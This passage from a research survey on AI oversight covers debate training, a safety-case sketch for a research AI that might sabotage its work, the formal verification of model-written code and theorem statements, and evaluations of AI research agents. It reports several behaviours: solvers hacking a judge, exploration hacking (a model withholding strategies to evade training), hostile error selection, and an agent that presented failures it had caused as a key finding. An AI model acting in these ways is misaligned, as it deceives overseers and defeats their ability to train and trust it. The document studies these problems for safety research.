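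Selecting solutions with the judge alone raised the judge's scores on programming problems and Lean proofs but lowered the share of correct solutions. Adding a critic reduced this hacking. On visual puzzles, the judge alone raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points. Rebuttals helped on the programming problems and puzzles but hurt on the Lean proofs. Selecting stronger critiques made no significant difference on any of the three tasks, so an ordinary prompted critic seemed to be enough.

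Kenton and colleagues found the opposite in preliminary training runs, where a frozen critic did no better than no critic. Best-of-*n* may apply too little pressure to defeat a frozen critic. It chooses among solutions that the model already writes, one question at a time, whereas a model in training can learn a trick on one problem and use it on thousands of others. Kenton and colleagues also found that the solver's skill at persuading the judge carried over to new problems more easily than its skill at mathematics. Arcadia Alignment acknowledges that its method can't detect tricks that spread this way, and its main results come from only 28 questions.

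### Four claims for a safety case

A developer who relies on debate training would have to argue that the resulting model is safe to use. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* outlines such an argument for a system that does AI research inside a company and might sabotage that research, for example by reporting false results. The argument rests on four claims.

| Claim | Evidence from these experiments |
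|---|---|
| Training has brought both debaters close to their best possible play. | Some signs that learning had levelled off |
| Debaters that play this well are wrong in at most a small share of cases. | Mixed, and only for tasks with checkable answers |
| That share stays small while the system is in use. | Indirect |
| The system can't cause unacceptable harm with that share of errors. | None |

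On the first claim, Kenton and colleagues had Alice and Bob debate slightly earlier and later versions of each other. Neither clearly improved after about 40% of the training run. This suggests that learning had levelled off, but the debaters may have missed better strategies.

A model might even avoid a strategy on purpose so that training can't reinforce it, which Buhl and colleagues call exploration hacking. For instance, Bob might never use a counterargument he wants to keep secret. One test they suggest is to keep training Bob while Alice stays fixed and see whether her reward falls. They don't yet know how to rule out exploration hacking reliably, and these experiments didn't look for it.

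The second claim has the most evidence for and against it. Under a word limit, the judge's verdicts stayed closely tied to the truth for much longer with debate than without it. Without a limit, Bob's best strategy was to exploit the judge's bias. Even at peak accuracy, Alice got about one answer in four wrong. Many of those errors may reflect a lack of ability, but they still count, because Buhl and colleagues define honesty as giving correct answers. The claim also requires that debaters can't win with false arguments by hiding the flaws. These experiments hardly tested that, because the judge could read every solution in full.

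For the third claim, the developer would keep training the system through debate while it is in use. Continued training would do harm if the judge became easier to fool over time, so the stability that Kenton and colleagues observed is encouraging. But they measured it on new problems of the same kind as the training problems, and a research system would constantly face unfamiliar kinds.

The fourth claim depends on where and how the company uses the system, so no experiment on maths problems can establish it. In the sketch, the system works in an offline data centre that the developers reset after each task, and its final papers must pass several further debates. The developers can't assume that the remaining errors are harmless accidents. If the system makes 10,000 decisions and gets 0.1% of them wrong, the company has to be safe even if a hostile model chose which ten to get wrong.

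## Whether the right task was solved

A solver can carry out every step of a plan correctly and still answer the wrong question, as in the caffeine example at the start. The checks described so far would usually miss this because they compare each step with the plan, without checking whether the plan fits what the person wanted.

In *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts*, Councilman, Fu and colleagues (2025) had six language models write short programs in Ansible, a language for managing remote computers. One request was to copy a file from one location to another. The researchers meant both locations to be on the remote computer, but every model wrote code that copied the file there from the controller, the computer that runs Ansible. The request could mean either, and Ansible's copy command copies from the controller by default.

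Suppose a solver's transcript begins with that reading of the request and continues with the code. A critic would find that every line of code follows from the reading. An opponent in a debate could name no faulty line, and any line would pass a spot check. A logic solver could prove that the code does what the first line describes. Only the first line is in doubt, and it is a reasonable reading of the request. Asking again wouldn't help either, since all six models read the request the same way.

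### Making the plan part of the debate

The basic version of doubly-efficient debate starts from instructions that both sides accept. Brown-Cohen and colleagues extend it to tasks where the model writes its own plan. The model must justify the plan step by step, and the opponent can dispute any part of the plan or the justification.

Together, the plan and its justification form a witness, *w*. In complexity theory, a witness is extra information that makes a claim easy to check, such as the factors of a number that someone says isn't prime. The protocol has two steps:

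1. Model A writes a witness *w* for the question *x*.
2. A, its opponent B and the verifier V hold the usual debate, but about a computation *M* that takes both *x* and *w* as input. *M* first checks that every step of the plan and its justification is clearly correct, and then executes the plan.

Theorem 7.1 applies when every question put to people has one fixed answer. It assumes that if A's claim is true, some witness of polynomial length makes *M* accept, and that if the claim is false, no witness does. The honest debater then needs O(*T*) time, where *T* now includes the steps that check the plan. The verifier's time and the number of human answers have the same bounds as in the basic debate.

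Theorem 7.2 applies when people disagree. It requires *M* to be *K*-Lipschitz and to accept with probability above 2/3 for some witness if the claim is true, and below 1/3 for every witness if it is false. The protocol then has the same bounds, completeness and soundness as the basic stochastic debate.

If the claim is false, *M* rejects every witness, so A has to defend a false result in an ordinary debate, which B can win. If the claim is true, A can write a witness that *M* accepts and then defend a true result.

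In the caffeine review, A might justify the plan's use of exam results by writing that they measure learning, and B can object that caffeine may just keep students awake. If A states that 90% of people would find the justification clearly correct but only half do, A loses before reaching any of the trials.

The theorems assume that the honest debater already has a good plan, so they don't count the work of finding one. As with the passages of a contract, a long justification can also fail even if nearly everyone approves of each step. Suppose one person judges each step and 99% of people would approve it. A plan and justification with 40 steps in total would pass 66.9% of the time, just above the required two thirds, but one with 41 steps would pass 66.2%. Taking a majority vote on each step would again help wherever most people agree.

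A harder problem is that V asks people in general, not the researcher who set the task. Suppose the researcher cares about what students remember a year later but asks only whether caffeine improves learning. Most people might reasonably accept exam results as a measure of learning, so B would lose by objecting. The researcher would have to state that requirement in the question, or personally settle any dispute about what the question means.

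### Plans that people could not have judged

Like the rest of the transcript, the justification must be something careful people could judge, given enough time. Some plans won't meet this requirement. For example, a model might learn from thousands of studies that an unusual test predicts long-term memory better than exams do, but be unable to explain why.

If people say the justification isn't clearly correct, *M* rejects the plan. That is safe, but the model then has to use a plan that people can follow, and that plan may be worse. If people approve the justification because it sounds convincing, the plan counts as correct under the theorem whether or not the test works, because the theorem's only standard is human judgement.

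### Asking the user to confirm a formal request

Councilman and colleagues argue that only the user can say whether a specification matches what they want, because nobody else knows it. Their system, Astrogator, is designed to make that judgement easy:

1. A model or a person rewrites the request as a formal query in restricted English. For the related task of moving a file, the query reads: move file from remote "/scratch/file.txt" to remote "/home/user/data.txt".
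2. The user confirms that the query matches their intention.
3. A language model writes a program from the original request.
4. An ordinary program, the verifier, works out how the code would change the computer and compares this with the query.
5. The verifier lists anything the code assumes or adds, such as a user account that must already exist, and the user approves or rejects it.

The word "remote" in the query determines the answer to the question that all six models got wrong. The query also leaves out details that the user may not be able to judge. A user who wants the Python package numpy writes "numpy", and a hand-built database supplies each operating system's name for it.

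The last step is necessary because nobody writes down every detail. Let *U* be the set of programs that the user would accept, and *S* the set that satisfy the query. If the query is right, *S* contains all of *U*, but it usually contains other programs too. Only the user can tell whether a program that the verifier has shown to be in *S* is also in *U*.

Councilman and colleagues tested the verifier on 21 tasks. Six models each wrote ten programs per task, for a total of 1,260. Tests on virtual machines, with a few checks by hand, showed that 334 programs were correct. The verifier accepted 277 of those (83%) and rejected 856 of the 926 incorrect ones (92%). It rejected many correct programs because the database held only one acceptable answer where several would work, such as two valid locations for the same program.

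Of the programs that the verifier accepted, 80% were correct, or 93% without the copying task. That task accounted for 49 of the 70 incorrect programs accepted. Its code would work if the controller happened to hold a file with the right contents, so the verifier accepted it and listed that condition as an assumption. A user could have rejected the assumption, but the experiment did not include that step.

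The experiment provides little evidence about whether users would confirm the right query, because the researchers wrote all the queries themselves. It also used short tasks in a specialised language. A query for the caffeine review would need a precise meaning for "learning", which is the part of the question most open to dispute.

### How often a formal statement misses the meaning

In mathematics, the formal request is the statement of the theorem, which people still have to check even when Lean has verified the proof. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) measured how often such a statement differs in meaning from the original. They had AI systems translate 227 statements from university textbooks into Lean. They checked whether each translation compiled, meaning that Lean accepted it as well formed, and had two language models grade whether it kept the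 original meaning.

The best of the eight systems in the main comparison was an agent that used GPT-5.2 with search tools and feedback from Lean. Its translations compiled for 87.2% of the statements, but the graders accepted its translations for only 57.7% of them. Human reviewers confirmed that real errors accounted for at least 23.8 percentage points of this 29.5-point difference. Lean's feedback was the main reason the agent's translations compiled more often, but nearly half of that gain came from translations that failed the test of meaning.

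Newer models do much better. When GPT-5.2 was the only grader, it accepted 83% of the translations by each of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, compared with 21% of its own single attempts. It rejected 54 of the two newer models' translations that compiled, but a further review found real errors in only 4 of them. Claude Opus 5.5 took part in that review, so it was partly judging its own work. But Lean also proved that nine pairs of translations with different grades were equivalent, which supports the conclusion that the grader was often wrong.

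Research mathematics is harder to state, even for experts. Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026), in *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, spent ten months writing the main results of 50 papers in Lean by hand. They started with the results easiest to state and reviewed every statement in depth. AI models then audited the statements and found mistakes in 11.

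For another seven papers, the audit showed that the published theorem was false as printed because it lacked an assumption, usually a trivial one. One theorem required a positive quantity to be no larger than an expression that equals zero in the smallest case. A literal translation of that theorem would also have been false, so Browning and colleagues aimed to state what the mathematicians had meant, and asked them when this was unclear.

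Larger collections of formal statements have similar problems. Browning and colleagues report that FormalConjectures, a collection of 3,604 statements, mostly of open problems, has needed 511 corrections to its translations. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) found errors in about 40% of the formal statements in a widely used set of competition problems.

Some errors are hard to see because the formula looks right. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) found statements whose meaning had changed because of how Lean subtracts natural numbers. When the result would be negative, Lean gives zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0.

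One way to catch such an error is to test what the statement implies. In *The Faithfulness Gap*, Mohammad and Sheikh (2026) have a model list facts that should follow from the original sentence, or that should imply it, and then use Lean to test whether the same holds for the translation. On their own benchmark, this method caught 89.6% of the translations that had changed the meaning, compared with 63.3% for a language model judge. The method wrongly flagged 3% of the faithful translations. But it still relies on a model to read the original sentence, so it would miss an error if that model misread the sentence the same way the translator did.

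### Plans and execution in open-ended research

A theorem at least has a written statement to compare with the translation, but in open-ended research, part of the task is to decide what would count as an answer.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the main questions of two AI papers that were not yet public. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had about six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' work as they would a conference submission. They rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1.

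The agents did nearly all the engineering without help. They reviewed the literature, fixed broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, and their first ideas resembled the authors' own. They mainly failed at judging what evidence would answer the question. They tested ambitious ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial data sets, and abandoned the ideas when the tests failed. One agent tried six statistics for detecting when new data differ from what a model expects. When none worked well, it concluded that the model's internal activity offers no useful signal, an inference one author called "a huge leap".

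In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) found a similar problem when they tested models on work from their own research group, Epoch AI. GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but gave them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about what those models could do.

The table separates these failures by where they arose.

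| Failure | Source | Where it arose | Could a check of single steps find it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing ideas on small, hand-picked data sets | Kirgis and colleagues | Plan | Only if the agent must justify its choice of data |
| Stopping exploration after 5 of 42 planned hours | Kirgis and colleagues | Execution | Yes |
| Inferring from six failed statistics that no signal exists | Kirgis and colleagues | Conclusion | Yes |
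| Giving the tested models too few tokens | Hong and colleagues | Execution | Yes |
| Reporting the resulting failures as a finding | Hong and colleagues | Conclusion | Yes, if the checker knows about the limit |

The second row shows why it isn't enough for a person to approve the plan at the start. The agent had planned to compare three methods but settled on the first after some early positive results. Someone who approved the original plan would have approved a different study from the one the agent carried out. Each major change of plan would need its own justification and another chance for someone to object.

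The evidence from Kirgis and colleagues is limited to two papers. The graders knew that AI had written the work, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, the team acknowledges that it is known for a particular position in the debate about AI progress. Another run with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software had nearly all the same failures, but stronger models have come out since.

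Those stronger models still fall short on professional work. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported results for six models on tasks from Epoch AI. None met Epoch AI's standard for its own staff on any task.

### Whether written criteria can replace the person

The person who set the task can't grade every attempt, so many researchers write a list of what a good answer must contain, often called a rubric, and have a model grade attempts against it.

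The study by Zhang and colleagues offers some of the best evidence that this can work. Two model graders used a rubric to score each translation's faithfulness from 0 to 10, and a translation was accepted only if both gave it at least 9. On a random sample, the result matched the majority of three human reviewers in 54 of 59 cases (92%). Pairs of reviewers agreed with each other in only 76% to 91% of cases, so the graders did about as well as another person would have. They also erred on the side of caution, since the reviewers confirmed 44 of the 46 acceptances but only 10 of the 13 rejections.

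That task suits a rubric because the grader can see both the original sentence and the translation, and nothing important depends on a wish the user left unstated. Even so, human grades aren't always a reliable standard. *Fyan* (2026) compared two automatic graders on 300 expert-labeled translations. By the original labels, only the first grader was right on 22 items and only the second on 45. After the researchers rechecked the labels, the counts were 43 and 24, which reversed the ranking.

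Rubrics seem less able to replace the person in open-ended work. In October, the two best models that Hong and colleagues tested met 65% of the rubric items on average, but the researchers say a person who submitted the same work would have had every task rejected or sent back for revision. By November, Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and still completed no task to the staff standard. A high average doesn't show that the work is usable, because a single unmet item can make it unusable. If a task had 20 items and a model met each one independently 82% of the time, it would meet all 20 only about once in 50 attempts.

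Rubric items also differ in importance. Kirgis and colleagues let their agents request reviews from another AI agent, which used a conference's review form. This reviewer found many of the same faults as the human experts, including the hand-picked data. But it listed the most serious faults among many minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning the study. The human experts said clearly which faults made the papers unpublishable.

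A rubric could still reduce the person's work by selecting which cases to review. For GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, a person could have reviewed the 54 translations that GPT-5.2 rejected and skipped the several hundred it accepted, at the risk of missing a few errors. Reviewing only the rejections would have saved no work on the two research papers, because the AI reviewer never accepted a draft. Both papers were bad, so Kirgis and colleagues can't tell whether the reviewer would have recognised a good one.
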